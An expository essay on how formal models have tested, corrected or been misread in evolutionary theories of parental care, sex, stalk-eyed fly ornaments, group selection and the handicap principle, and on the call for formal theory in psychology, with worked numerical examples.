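Henshaw, Fromhage and Jones (2019), in *Sex roles and the evolution of parental care specialization*, accept the corrected theory but say it does not explain the exceptions well, such as some pipefish, wading birds and beetles in which males invest more in the young and females compete for mates. They suggest that parents specializing in different tasks may make such reversals possible, though rare.

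### What simulations added

Long and Weissing (2023), in *Transient polymorphisms in parental care strategies drive divergence of sex roles*, simulated individual animals instead of deriving equations for their fitness. In a simulation of this kind the Fisher condition holds automatically, because the program gives each offspring a mother and a father. In the simplest version, the sexes were identical and mated at random. The chance that a brood survived was proportional to

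T² / (T² + 20²),

where T is the total number of days of care from both parents.

The simulations began with about 2,000 animals of each sex, all of which cared for 20 days. Within 800 generations both sexes had cut this to about five days. The formula gives a value of 0.2 for ten days of total care and 0.5 for 20, so many more young died. But each parent did better if the other provided the extra care. At such low levels, each additional day adds more to survival than the day before, so selection favoured animals that cared a lot or not at all. Both sexes split into carers and non-carers, and then one sex took over nearly all the care. When the sexes started equal, females became the carers in half the runs and males in the other half.

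This contradicts both Kokko and Jennions's prediction of equal care and Fromhage and Jennions's prediction of drifting shares. According to Long and Weissing, the equations failed to predict this result because they assumed that all members of a sex behave almost alike. The split lasted only a few hundred generations in these runs, but it determined the outcome.

Long and Weissing also made one sex wait longer between broods, as a female might while producing new eggs. In most cases this sex was more likely to become the main carer, as Trivers had predicted, even though the simulated animals mated at random and paternity was certain. Long and Weissing first tried very high and very low mortality during the wait, and concluded that Trivers's prediction was right but his reasoning was wrong. When they later tried intermediate mortality, the sex with the longer wait usually did less of the caring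 if the difference in waiting time was small. They write that they have no fully convincing explanation for this.

Theorists also disagree about how parental care and sexual selection affect each other. In Long and Weissing's simulations, the division of care changed first, and female choosiness and male ornaments followed. *The correlation between anisogamy and sexual selection intensity*, an overview of the theory, holds that care and sexual selection each affect the other. In a comparison of species, *Demographic causes and social consequences of adult sex ratio variation* found a link between the ratio of adult males to females and the division of care, but the link disappeared once the analysis included mate choice. That counts against the idea that a shortage of one sex directly determines which parent cares. The evidence is correlational, however, so it cannot show whether care or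 mate choice evolved first.

### Does sex increase variation?

An asexual female can put all her reproductive effort into daughters, who can themselves bear young, whereas a sexual female typically spends half of hers on sons. Other things being equal, an asexual lineage should therefore grow twice as fast as a sexual one. John Maynard Smith formalized this problem, which biologists call the twofold cost of sex. The usual verbal explanation for why sex persists is that it shuffles genes, which makes offspring more varied, and that this variation helps a population adapt.

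A model with two genes is enough to test the first step. Suppose each individual has one copy of each gene, with allele A or a for the first and B or b for the second, and each A or B adds 1 to a trait such as height. Half the population is AB, with a trait value of 2, and half is ab, with a value of 0. The mean is 1 and every individual is 1 away from it, so the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 1.

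Suppose the population now mates at random and the two genes recombine freely. Recombination changes which alleles occur together but not how common each allele is. It produces Ab and aB individuals, whose trait value is 1, and the variance falls to 0.75 after one generation and 0.625 after two. At equilibrium all four types are equally common and the variance is 0.5, so sex has halved the variance. If the population had instead started as half Ab and half aB, every individual would have had the same value, and sex would have raised the variance from 0 to 0.5.

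The second step, from more variation to higher fitness, can also fail. Suppose individuals of medium height have a fitness of 1 and those at either extreme have a fitness of 0.8. The table compares each starting population with the equilibrium it would reach if recombination alone changed the mix of types.

| Starting population | Variance at the start | Variance at equilibrium | Mean fitness at the start | Mean fitness at equilibrium |
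|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half AB, half ab | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Half Ab, half aB | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |

In the top row, sex reduces variation and raises fitness. In the bottom row, it increases variation and lowers fitness. The bottom row is more troubling because this kind of selection itself makes Ab and aB more common. If the four types start out equally common and selection acts once, the extreme types, AB and ab, fall from 50 to 44.4 per cent of the survivors. Asexual offspring of these survivors have a mean fitness of 0.911. Sexual offspring are more varied, but their mean fitness is only 0.906 because recombination rebuilds some of the combinations that selection removed.

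More variation can still help if conditions change. If being tall becomes an advantage, an asexual population of Ab and aB individuals has no differences in height for selection to act on until a mutation arises. A sexual population soon produces AB individuals, which can then spread. So sex raises variation when alleles with similar effects tend to occur in different individuals, and the extra variation helps when selection favours a combination that is currently rare.

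Servedio and colleagues cite a 2009 review by Sarah Otto for the claims that sex need not increase variation and that more variation need not increase fitness. They also describe a 2004 model in which Otto and Scott Nuismer found that conflict between species, such as parasites and hosts, favours sex only in particular circumstances, which are probably rare. Biologists had long thought that such conflict would favour sex because each side keeps changing the conditions for the other. Other theorists have identified further conditions that favour sex, and "sex creates variation" is no longer an adequate explanation without specifying them.

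### Eyestalks and a driving X chromosome

In some species of stalk-eyed fly, the distance between a male's eyes is at least twice the length of his body. Males use their eyestalks in contests with one another, and females prefer males with long ones. When Gerald Wilkinson and colleagues bred flies for shorter eyestalks over many generations, the males fathered a smaller proportion of sons than expected. Some males carry an X chromosome with meiotic drive, which means it passes to more than half of their offspring. These males have mostly daughters because their sperm with a Y chromosome seem to degenerate.

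In 1998 the group proposed that genes for long eyestalks were on a Y chromosome that resisted drive. A female who chose a long-stalked male would then have a normal share of sons, which seems like an advantage because drive makes males scarce.

Klaus Reinhold and colleagues tested the idea with a mathematical model in 1999. In the model, females who preferred males with a resistant Y had lower fitness than females who did not choose, so the preference would not evolve. It could evolve, however, if long eyestalks went with an X chromosome that does not drive. The results differ because a father passes his Y only to his sons and his X only to his daughters, so a resistant Y does not stop him from giving his daughters a driving X.

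In the same year, Wilkinson and Russell Lande worked out that the revised hypothesis holds only if the genes for eyestalk length and for drive lie close together on the X. Otherwise recombination would separate them, as it separates A from B in the example above, and long eyestalks would no longer show that a male lacked the driver.

This gave experimenters a reason to look for the eyestalk genes on the X. In 2005 Wilkinson and other colleagues reported that an inversion, a reversed stretch of chromosome, links these genes to drive. Recombination between an inverted stretch and a normal one is rare, so long eyestalks stay with the non-driving X. The X chromosome explained over 30 per cent of the difference in relative eyespan between lines bred for longer and shorter eyestalks, according to *Length polymorphism and head shape association among genes with polyglutamine repeats*.

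That evidence came from laboratory flies. Cotton, Földvári and colleagues studied 12 wild populations and reported the first direct evidence from nature that a male's eyespan signals whether he carries meiotic drive (*Male eyespan size is associated with meiotic drive in wild stalk-eyed flies*, 2014). Paczolt, Welsh and Wilkinson later controlled how freely females could mate over 11 generations (*X chromosome drive is constrained by sexual selection and influences ornament evolution*, 2023). When they removed sexual selection, the driving X became more common, as expected if such selection normally holds it back.

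Servedio and colleagues credit the models with redirecting this research. Geneticists might have found the link anyway, but from the models they knew which chromosome to examine and what arrangement of genes to expect there. The models overturned only the proposed reason. Females do prefer long eyestalks, and eyestalk length is connected with drive.

### Why nobody could dispute the count

In all three cases, the models relied on rules that proponents of the verbal arguments already accepted. Every offspring has one mother and one father, recombination leaves allele frequencies unchanged, and fathers pass their X chromosome to daughters and their Y to sons. A biologist defending Trivers's argument could not reply that the first rule was unrealistic, as one can with an assumption about crowding in the debate over Williams's hypothesis. Kokko and Jennions knew of no mathematical model that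 assumed that past investment determines present care. To model parental care, a theorist has to calculate future fitness, and past investment does not enter that calculation. Yet many verbal accounts went on citing Trivers's claim without explaining it.

Theorists can accept the rule that neither sex can breed more often on average when the sexes are equally common, and still misapply it. In 1977 Maynard Smith published a model of parental care that did not specify where deserting males found their new mates. The omission went unnoticed for many years, and one of the solutions that others eventually proposed was also flawed. Jennions and Fromhage (2017), in *Not all sex ratios are equal*, explain why the rule is so easy to misuse. Biologists can measure the sex ratio at birth, at maturity, among all adults or among those ready to mate, and the rule does not apply to every measure of reproduction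 at each stage. Fromhage and Jennions trust that their own model gets this right, but warn that the literature is "hardly a recommendation for uncritical acceptance of such assurances".

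## When the model misled or was misread: altruism in haystacks and the handicap principle

Evolutionary biologists have argued about how far to trust simple models since at least 1959, when the ornithologist Ernst Mayr criticized what he called "beanbag genetics". In the models of the early population geneticists, he wrote, evolution amounted to adding beans to a bag and taking others out. The models gave each gene a fixed effect on fitness, but in real organisms the effect depends on which other genes are present. Mayr asked what Fisher, Wright and Haldane had actually contributed to evolutionary theory.

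Haldane replied in *A Defense of Beanbag Genetics* (1964) that verbal arguments about evolution are insecure until someone has done the algebra. He compared mathematics to scaffolding inside which biologists can build a theory in words. One of his examples was the peppered moth, whose dark form had replaced the pale one in industrial parts of England within about fifty generations. In 1924 Haldane had calculated that dark moths must have left roughly 50 per cent more offspring than pale ones. Few biologists then believed that selection could be so strong, but fieldwork in the 1950s supported him. His calculation treated the colour gene in isolation, like a bean in a bag, but this did little harm because the speed of the replacement depends on how many more offspring dark moths left, not on why they left more.

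In the same year, John Maynard Smith published a model in which a simplification did affect the answer.

### The haystack model

In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards claimed that animals hold back from breeding for the good of their group. Maynard Smith (1964), in *Group Selection and Kin Selection*, asked whether selection between groups could favour such restraint. He imagined mice that live in haystacks. A single fertilized female colonizes each haystack, and her descendants breed there for several generations. Then the mice from all the haystacks leave, mix and found new colonies. A haystack with only altruists sends out more colonists than one with only selfish mice.

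Maynard Smith also assumed that selfish mice always replace all the altruists in any mixed haystack before the mice leave, which saved him from tracking the two types inside each haystack. He found that altruism could spread only under narrow conditions, and many biologists took the model as evidence that group selection rarely matters.

An asexual version with two founders per haystack shows what the assumption does. Let p be the share of altruists among all founders. A haystack sends out 1 + K units of colonists if both founders were altruists and 1 unit otherwise. If every mixed haystack ends up selfish, the share of altruists among the next founders is

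p′ = (1 + K)p² / (1 + Kp²),

which is greater than p only if p > 1/K. If all-altruist haystacks send out five times as many colonists as the others, K is 4, and altruists can spread only if they already make up more than a quarter of the population. Rare altruists cannot spread at all. They nearly always share a haystack with a selfish founder, so they leave no altruistic descendants.

Without the assumption, we have to calculate what happens in a mixed haystack in each generation. Suppose that when altruists make up a share x of the mice, a selfish mouse leaves 1 + 0.5x offspring and an altruist leaves 0.9 + 0.5x. Each founder starts with a large brood, so an altruist receives a negligible share of the benefit it provides. The table gives the results when altruists are rare in the population as a whole.

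| Generations in the haystack | Altruists' final share of a mixed haystack | Descendants of an altruistic founder, relative to a selfish founder in an all-selfish haystack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 1.15 |
| 5 | 40% | 1.83 |
| 10 | 30% | 2.66 |

Under Maynard Smith's assumption, every number in the last two columns would be zero. The altruists' share shrinks within each mixed haystack, but mixed haystacks grow so much faster than all-selfish ones that altruists become more common overall. Once altruists are common, selfish mice cannot spread, because a selfish founder that shares a haystack with an altruist leaves 2.8 descendants after five generations, while an altruist in an all-altruist haystack leaves 5.4.

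D. S. Wilson made this kind of change to the original sexual model in *Altruism in Mendelian Populations Derived from Sibling Groups* (1987). He modeled selection inside the haystacks explicitly and found that altruism could evolve under much broader conditions than Maynard Smith had allowed. Servedio and colleagues say that logistical assumptions must not change a model's results qualitatively. Maynard Smith's assumption looks logistical, but it nearly determined the result by itself.

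The assumption is sometimes right. In the example above, selfish mice do eventually take over a mixed haystack, and if haystacks lasted for 37 generations, a rare altruist would leave fewer descendants than a selfish founder elsewhere. The example also favours altruism because haystacks grow without limit and all their colonists have somewhere to go, so relatives do not compete as they do in Taylor's model. Kin selection can also explain why altruism spreads in the example. Half of the mice in a new mixed haystack descend from the altruistic founder, so relatedness is one half when altruists are rare, and Hamilton's rule favours altruism because 0.5 × 0.5 is greater than 0.1.

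### Zahavi's handicaps

The handicap principle has almost the opposite history. Theorists first rejected it, then accepted it because of a mathematical model, and some now argue that the model was about something else.

In 1975 Amotz Zahavi asked why a female should trust a male's display when a low-quality male would gain by faking one. He proposed that displays such as the peacock's train are handicaps. They reduce survival, so a male that survives with one has passed a test. Zahavi later argued that signals are honest because they are wasteful, since only an animal with plenty can spare what it wastes. He thought that a special process, "signal selection", favoured waste in signals while ordinary selection favoured efficiency in everything else. He applied the principle to all communication, even between the cells of one body.

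The first difficulty was that offspring inherit the handicap. The handicap can also fail to tell a female anything about a male's quality. Suppose half of all males are good, with an 80 per cent chance of surviving to breed, and half are poor, with a 40 per cent chance. If a long tail halves every male's chance, two thirds of the long-tailed survivors are good, the same proportion as among the short-tailed survivors.

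If a long tail instead lowers every male's chance of survival by 30 percentage points, 50 per cent of good males survive and 10 per cent of poor ones. Five sixths of the long-tailed survivors are then good, so the tail is informative. But a female who chooses a long-tailed male will have long-tailed sons. If offspring inherited quality and tail entirely from their father, her sons would have a 43 per cent chance of survival, compared with 67 per cent for the sons of a short-tailed male. Her daughters, who do not grow the tail, would have a 73 per cent chance instead of 67. She loses more through her sons than she gains through her daughters. Her choice could still benefit her if long-tailed sons attracted many more mates, but that is Fisher's explanation of ornaments, which Zahavi rejected.

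Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, describe three early attempts to model Zahavi's argument, none of which supported it. In one, Maynard Smith (1976) let only males express the handicap, so that daughters inherited their father's quality without the handicap's cost, but the idea still did not work. Richard Dawkins remarked that if costs were attractive in themselves, selection should produce males with only one leg and one eye. In 1986 Mark Kirkpatrick analysed several genetic models, including some in which a male's condition affected his display, and concluded that "the handicap mechanism does not work". Andrew Pomiankowski replied that it does work, but only sometimes. One of his conditions was that the cost of the display and the effects of good genes do not simply multiply, as they do for the tail that halves survival.

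In 1977, Zahavi published a second proposal in a two-page letter. He suggested that males adjust their displays to their condition, because a display of a given size burdens a male in poor condition more than one in good condition. He wrote that such a display could be useful "with very small cost". He did not explain how this fitted with his earlier claim, and most biologists treated the new proposal as a version of the same principle.

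### Two small signalling games

We don't need genetics to check whether honesty requires waste. Suppose an animal is either strong or weak, others cannot see which, and they reward any animal that gives a certain signal. The signal is honest if its benefit exceeds its cost for strong animals, and its cost exceeds its benefit for weak ones.

In the first game, the benefit is 3 for both types, but the signal costs the strong 2 and the weak 4. In the second, the signal costs both types 2, but the benefit is 5 for the strong and 1 for the weak. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024), a paper on how AI may affect cooperation, describes both ways of separating the types. Two more games show what happens when the costs change.

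| Game | Strong: benefit − cost | Weak: benefit − cost | Who signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different costs | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 − 4 = −1 | Only the strong |
| Different benefits | 5 − 2 = 3 | 1 − 2 = −1 | Only the strong |
| Free for the strong | 3 − 0 = 3 | 3 − 4 = −1 | Only the strong |
| Same costs and benefits | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 | Everyone |

Signals are honest in the first two games, although in the second the signal would cost the weak no more than the strong. In the third, the signal is honest and costs the strong nothing. In the fourth, signalling costs every signaller 2 and the signal is uninformative. So a cost to honest signallers is neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. Honesty depends on the trade-off between cost and benefit that each type faces. In the first game, the signal stays honest because it would cost a weak animal 4, but no animal ever bears that cost because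 the weak do not signal.

Begging by young animals is a real example of the second game. Calling for food may harm a hungry chick and a well-fed one equally, but the hungry chick gains more from being fed. Charles Godfray modelled begging in 1991, and biologists often called his model a handicap model too, although the difference in benefits is what keeps the chicks honest.

### What Grafen's model showed

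In 1990 Alan Grafen published two papers that changed most biologists' minds about Zahavi. In the first, males differ in a quality that females cannot see. Each male chooses how much to advertise, and females judge his quality from that. Grafen looked for an evolutionarily stable outcome, in which no male would do better by advertising more or less and no female would do better by judging differently. He reported that the signals in such an outcome are honest and costly, and that they are costlier for lower-quality males. He wrote that Zahavi's major claims "are thus vindicated", and that any character that signals quality must be a handicap.

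Maynard Smith publicly apologized to Zahavi, Dawkins revised his opinion in the second edition of *The Selfish Gene*, and textbooks adopted the handicap principle. Economists already had a very similar model. In 1973 Michael Spence showed that education can reveal a worker's ability even if it teaches nothing useful, provided it is harder for less able workers to obtain.

Penn and Számadó argue that Grafen's model supports Zahavi's second proposal, in which males display as much as is best for them given their condition, rather than the claim that signals are honest because they are wasteful. Males in the model reduce their survival only as far as the extra matings make up for it, so they waste nothing. Critics of some theorems about AI call a related mistake premise shifting, which means proving a claim that resembles the premise an argument needs but differs from it.

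Penn and Számadó also argue that the equations do not support Grafen's result about cost. They determine only the marginal cost, the extra cost of signalling a little more. Suppose that a male of quality q sends a signal of size a. Females' response is worth a to him, and the signal costs him a²/(2q). His net gain is

a − a²/(2q),

which is largest when a = q. Every male therefore reveals his quality exactly, and a male of quality 4 pays a cost of 2.

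Now suppose that the females' response is worth only a/2, but the display also benefits the male in another way worth a/2, such as by keeping rivals off. After subtracting this second benefit, the signal's net cost to him is a²/(2q) − a/2. His net gain is the same as before, so every male still sends a signal equal to his quality, but the net cost of that signal is now zero. A male would still lose by cheating. If a male of quality 2 sends a signal of 4, his net cost is 2, and he gains only 1 more from females than he would with an honest signal.

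Grafen's model excludes such cases by assumption. Számadó, Zachar, Czégel and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, identify two assumptions that biologists usually add to these models: that cost always rises with the size of the signal, and that males of the lowest quality do not signal and incur no cost. The second version of the example breaks the first assumption, because the cost falls below zero for small signals before it rises. Signals have to be costly under both assumptions, but without those assumptions honest signals can also be cost-free or even beneficial in themselves.

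Both assumptions are reasonable for many displays, and Penn and Számadó themselves concede that the assumption about the lowest-quality males may be realistic. Grafen may therefore be right that many honest signals are costly, but he was wrong to present this as a consequence of honesty itself.

Grafen's papers also left Maynard Smith's original objection unanswered. The second paper includes genetics, but it assumes that a male's quality comes from his environment. Females gain by having more young with a better male, not by passing on his good genes, so the model cannot show whether those genes would outweigh the handicap their sons inherit. Grafen said that he was working on a version with inherited quality, but Penn and Számadó know of no publication. Georg Nöldeke and Larry Samuelson later built a model in which a female's success depends on her mate's survival, which his display reduces.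 They found an honest outcome only when that reduction did not affect the female's success.

### Is the handicap principle dead?

Part of the disagreement is about words. Some biologists now use "handicap principle" to mean Grafen's result, that signals stay honest because poor signallers would lose more than they gained by cheating. Grafen proved the principle in that sense, at least for signals that meet his assumptions. He also immediately qualified his most Zahavian statement, explaining that a signal reduces one component of fitness while increasing another by more. But if any trait with such a trade-off is a handicap, the word applies to nearly every adaptation, and Darwin had already described ornaments as having this trade-off. The disagreement over whether honesty requires costs is substantive. Grafen wrote that only costs enforce honesty, and the games above are counterexamples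 if "costs" means losses to honest signallers.

The same few researchers wrote much of the recent criticism, but others have reached a similar view by a different argument. *The balance model of honest sexual signaling* (Fromhage and Henshaw, 2022) shows that selection favours a rough balance between survival and mating success, because a male's fitness is roughly the product of the two. For example, if a male has q units to divide, puts a into display and keeps q − a for survival, his fitness is a(q − a), which is largest when he puts half into display. A male with 10 units displays at 5 and a male with 4 units displays at 2. If the poorer male raised his display to 3, his fitness would fall from 4 to 3. Each unit of display takes one unit of survival from either male, but the poorer male has less to spare. The size of the display therefore indicates quality without either male wasting anything.

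*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (2022) tested the theory in a game with human players. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2023) report in *The trade-offs of honest and dishonest signals* that players were honest in every treatment where strong and weak signallers faced different trade-offs, whether the honest signal was costly, free or profitable. This is good evidence that people respond to such incentives, but it cannot show which incentives peacocks or chicks face.

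Evidence from animals is harder to interpret. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, cite studies that failed to find the expected costs in peacocks' trains, bowerbirds' bowers and chicks' begging calls. They also point out that a costly signal can be honest for reasons other than its cost. Many studies measured only energy or hormones, which need not correspond to fitness. Számadó and colleagues also count Malte Andersson's widowbird experiments against Zahavi, because they show that long tails benefit males. But Zahavi also expected a benefit, because he held that males with handicaps attract more females, so the experiments do less to separate the two views than the paper suggests.

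Their 2025 paper goes further and proposes that differences in trade-offs are necessary and sufficient for honesty when signallers and receivers have conflicting interests. They predict dishonesty where the trade-offs are the same, as when a harmless butterfly can grow a toxic species' wing pattern as easily as the toxic species can. The general claim is probably true, but it may be nearly true by definition, because a stable honest signal is one that benefits some animals and would not benefit others, so their trade-offs must differ. As with the most general version of Hamilton's rule, biologists can predict something only by specifying how a trait affects survival and reproduction in a particular species.

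The older account is still repeated. *How online misinformation works* (2025) explains the peacock's tail as a signal that only a fit male can sustain, and cites both Zahavi and Grafen for the claim that this handicap makes the signal reliable.

### How biologists read models

Penn and Számadó offer several reasons for the success of the handicap principle. Eminent biologists endorsed it, and others followed. People already confused Zahavi's two proposals with each other, so they took proof of one as proof of both. Handicap models explain honesty by costs, and many readers also seem to have concluded that Grafen's model must be a handicap model because it explains honesty and includes costs. This doesn't follow, because a model can include costs without using them to explain honesty. The philosopher Jonathan Grose thinks that biologists gave mathematical models too much weight compared with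 evidence. Penn and Számadó reply that biologists ignored other models, including Peter Hurd's 1995 model, which showed that honest signals need not be costly.

Biologists may also avoid mathematical papers. In *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists* (2012), Tim Fawcett and Andrew Higginson examined 649 papers published in 1998 in three leading journals of ecology and evolution. Papers had 28 per cent fewer citations for each additional equation per page of the main text. Citations from non-theoretical papers were 35 per cent lower for the same increase, although other theorists tended to cite long papers dense with equations more often. Equations in an appendix made no difference to citations, which suggests that authors could keep more readers by moving equations there.

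Several scientists objected in letters to the same journal. Andrew Fernandes argued that the study gave no evidence that equations cause the problem. Papers with many equations may also deal with subjects that fewer biologists study. Nakul Chitnis and Thomas Smith thought the remedy was to teach biologists more mathematics, not to hide the equations. Citation counts are also a poor measure of understanding. Grafen's first paper was difficult for most biologists, yet they cited it very widely, often for a conclusion that its equations do not support.

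Maria Servedio asked about understanding more directly. She surveyed theoreticians in ecology and evolution about how empirical papers had used their models, and published the results in 2022. Nakagawa, Armitage and colleagues, in *Poor hypotheses and research waste in biology*, a preprint, summarize what the theoreticians reported:

| How empirical papers used the model | Share |
|---|---|
| Correctly, for a specific result | 45% |
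| In a non-specific way | 36% |
| Incorrectly | 19% |

Non-specific citations aren't necessarily mistakes, but 19 of the 64 papers that used a model for something specific (about 30%) got it wrong. The theoreticians were judging citations of their own work, so they may have been stricter than a neutral reader. They may also have been mistaken about what their models show, as Penn and Számadó think Grafen was.

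Nakagawa and colleagues argue that biology may have a theory crisis. By this they mean either that a field lacks testable formal theories or that researchers misinterpret the ones it has. They think misinterpretation is the main problem in ecology and evolution, which have plenty of models. One of their examples is Williams's hypothesis about ageing.

Another example is modern coexistence theory, which ecologists use to explain how competing species live side by side. It divides a species' growth rate into parts due to different mechanisms but makes few predictions of its own, so ecologists can present a study as motivated by theory without risking a result that would contradict it. Nakagawa and colleagues also describe researchers who form hypotheses before they understand a theory, interpret it loosely until it fits what they already believe, or ignore equally valid hypotheses that do not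 suit them.

The preprint makes a plausible case from examples and from Servedio's survey, but it does not measure how much research these practices waste. One of its practical proposals is that researchers who want to test a model first reproduce its results on a computer, then change its assumptions to see what happens. With the haystack model, this would mean changing what happens in a mixed haystack. Nakagawa and colleagues also want systematic maps of the models on a subject, like the existing systematic reviews of experiments. A map of signalling models would have placed Hurd's result next to Grafen's.

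## The argument over formal theory in psychology

Evolutionary biologists have plenty of formal models but, according to Nakagawa and colleagues, often misread them. Many psychologists think their own field runs many experiments but has too few theories precise enough to test.

In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl (1978) criticized theories in the "soft" areas of psychology, which include clinical, social and personality psychology. He wrote that researchers neither refute nor corroborate these theories, but lose interest in them, and the theories fade away. He listed 20 difficulties that come with the subject matter, but put part of the blame on the way psychologists use significance tests. Meehl (1990) described the usual course of a theory in more detail. Early enthusiasm leads to a great deal of research with ambiguous results, defenders amend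 the theory and add ad hoc hypotheses, and eventually experimenters move on.

### Why a significant result is weak evidence for a vague theory

Suppose a theory predicts only that neuroticism and depression are positively correlated. A psychologist collects data and tests the null hypothesis that the correlation is zero. If the data would be improbable under the null hypothesis, the result is statistically significant, and the psychologist counts it as support for the theory.

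Meehl objected that the null hypothesis is almost always false. Robinaugh, Haslbeck and colleagues explain in *Invisible hands and fine calipers* (2021) that most psychological variables are at least weakly correlated with one another, so a large enough sample will reject most null hypotheses whether or not the theory is true. For example, suppose that two variables have a very weak true correlation of 0.05, and that a worthless theory guesses its direction at random. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, the theory will get a significant result in the predicted direction about 4 per cent of the time with 100 participants, 18 per cent with 1,000 and 50 per cent with 10,000. More data therefore make the test easier to pass, whereas in physics they make it harder, because theories there often predict a particular value. Meehl called this contrast a methodological paradox in 1967.

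His remedy came from the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted scientists to make predictions that would probably fail if their theory were false. Suppose a theory predicts a correlation between 0.5 and 0.6. If the theory is false, every value from −1 to 1 is equally likely, so it passes only 5 per cent of the time. If it is true, it always passes. A psychologist who gave the theory a 10 per cent chance of being true beforehand should raise that to 69 per cent if it passes. If the theory had predicted only the direction of the correlation, passing in a huge sample should raise the chance to 18 per cent.

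Failed predictions are hard to interpret too. Meehl (2003) wrote out what an experiment actually tests:

T · [T_aux · C_p · A_I · C_n] → (O₁ ⊃ O₂)

T is the theory and T_aux the other theories the experiment relies on. C_p is the assumption that nothing else interferes, A_I covers the instruments, and C_n stands for the stated details of the experiment. If all five hold and the experimenter observes O₁, then O₂ should follow. If it does not, at least one of the five is false, but the experimenter does not know which.

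How much a failed prediction counts against the theory therefore depends on how likely the other four are to hold. Suppose the theory has an even chance of being true, each of the other four independently has an 80 per cent chance of holding, and the prediction comes true half the time if the theory or any of the four is false. A failed prediction then lowers the theory's probability only from 50 to 37 per cent. If each of the four were 99 per cent certain, the theory's probability would fall to about 4 per cent.

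### How the complaint returned

In the 2010s psychologists repeated many published experiments and often failed to reproduce the results. Reforms after this "replication crisis" focused on methods, such as preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collect data. In 2019 Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich objected that such reforms would give psychologists solid stones without helping them build a house. *Lack of Theory Building and Testing Impedes Progress* (Fried, 2021) opens with their remark.

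Oberauer and Lewandowsky (2019), in *Addressing the theory crisis in psychology*, argued that the best way to tie hypotheses firmly to theories is to turn the theories into computational models. They call a theory weak if researchers can derive a hypothesis from it only by adding many assumptions, often untested. When a prediction fails, the researchers can give up one of those assumptions and keep the theory. Grahek, Schaller and Tackett (2021), in *Anatomy of a Psychological Theory*, note that a psychologist who fails to find the predicted link between neuroticism and depression can always try another questionnaire. Fried's example is the "hidden moderator", an unknown difference between the original study and the replication, which lets psychologists keep any theory if they always accept it as an excuse.

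Fried also thinks that psychologists mistake well-fitting statistical models for tested theories. Consider three symptoms: rumination, insomnia and fatigue. On one theory, a common cause such as depression produces all three. If its correlations with them are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, then each pair of symptoms has a correlation equal to the product of two of these numbers:

| Pair | Correlation |
|---|---|
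| Rumination and insomnia | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |
| Rumination and fatigue | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| Insomnia and fatigue | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |

A rival theory has no common cause. In it, rumination causes insomnia, with an effect of 0.56, and both cause fatigue, with effects of about 0.36 and 0.22. The correlation between rumination and fatigue is then 0.36 + 0.56 × 0.22, or about 0.48, and the other two correlations also match the table. No amount of data on these correlations could show which theory is right.

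Fried demonstrated the same problem with ten variables and 10,000 simulated participants. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, a common-cause model scored 0.996 on data from a network of variables that affect one another, and a network model scored 1.0, after rounding, on data from a common cause. An experiment might distinguish the theories when correlations can't. In the example above, a treatment that improved only sleep would reduce fatigue under the second theory but not the first.

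### Proposals for building formal theories

Robinaugh and colleagues argue that so little changed in the four decades after Meehl's paper because he told psychologists how to test theories, but not how to construct a theory precise enough for his tests or improve one that had failed. They recommend formal theories as tools for thinking, judging explanations, improving measurement, developing theories further and collaborating on them.

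Robinaugh and colleagues' main argument is that a verbal theory often makes no definite prediction. They turned one verbal theory of panic attacks into four sets of equations, each consistent with its wording, and the four sets predicted different behaviour. More careful wording would help, but readers would still have to work out the consequences in their heads, which the researchers think is too difficult even for this simple theory.

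Guest and Martin describe research as a path on which each step limits the next, and they want psychologists to include a computational model on the way from theory to data. They call the result "open theory" because other people can see what it assumes. They predict more replication crises if psychologists don't build such models. Paul Smaldino has gone further and suggested that formal modelling is the only way for the field to advance, according to Oude Maatman's *Psychology's Theory Crisis, and why formal modelling cannot solve it* (2025). Others want a single theoretical framework for the whole field. The Center for Mind and Culture's blog post *Psychology Has a Theory Problem* reports that some researchers expect an overarching theory to emerge once psychologists have better models.

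*Theory Construction Methodology* (Borsboom, van der Maas and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed procedure. It has five steps, and two of the researchers have taught them to students at the University of Amsterdam. One of the paper's examples is a theory of psychosis.

1. Identify the phenomena, meaning stable and general patterns, not the results of one study. Hallucinations and delusions often occur together and have similar contents, and psychosis begins fairly suddenly.
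2. Formulate a "prototheory", a verbal explanation of these patterns. Researchers can borrow one from a field that understands similar patterns better. Students who read about feedback in other sciences might propose that hallucinations and delusions reinforce each other.
3. Turn the prototheory into equations or a computer program.
4. Check whether the model produces the phenomena. Students might find that sudden episodes occur in the simulation if the reinforcement is strong enough.
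5. Judge the theory as a whole, including how much it explains and how simple it is. Then revise it and repeat the steps as necessary.

Students also learn where a model fails. Suppose the severity of each symptom is always c times the severity of the other on the previous day. If c is 0.9, both symptoms fade. If c is 1.1, they grow without limit and after 50 days are 117 times as severe as at the start. Neither version produces an episode that levels off, so the students have to replace the straight-line relationship with one that flattens at high levels. This requirement is absent from the verbal statement that the symptoms reinforce each other.

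Borsboom and colleagues want theory construction to become a shared and teachable skill. They repeat the psychologist Walter Mischel's joke that his colleagues treat other people's theories like other people's toothbrushes, which no self-respecting person would use. Their course takes students about 160 hours. They don't claim that their method suits every part of psychology, because formalization may not be a realistic aim in some parts.

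Even with a model, it is not always clear whether a theory explains a phenomenon. *Productive Explanation* (van Dongen, van Bork and colleagues), a later paper by several of the same researchers, proposes an account of explanation that psychologists can use to judge their theories.

### Do formal models reduce underdetermination?

Philosophers say evidence underdetermines a theory when it also fits rival theories. Oude Maatman uses two forms of this idea to describe the theory crisis. In *contrastive* underdetermination, a successful prediction fits many theories, as with the three symptoms. In *holistic* underdetermination, researchers can blame a failed prediction on many assumptions other than the theory, as in Meehl's formula. He thinks psychology has a great deal of both, because its theories are vague about what their terms refer to, how the proposed mechanisms work and what could interfere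 with them.

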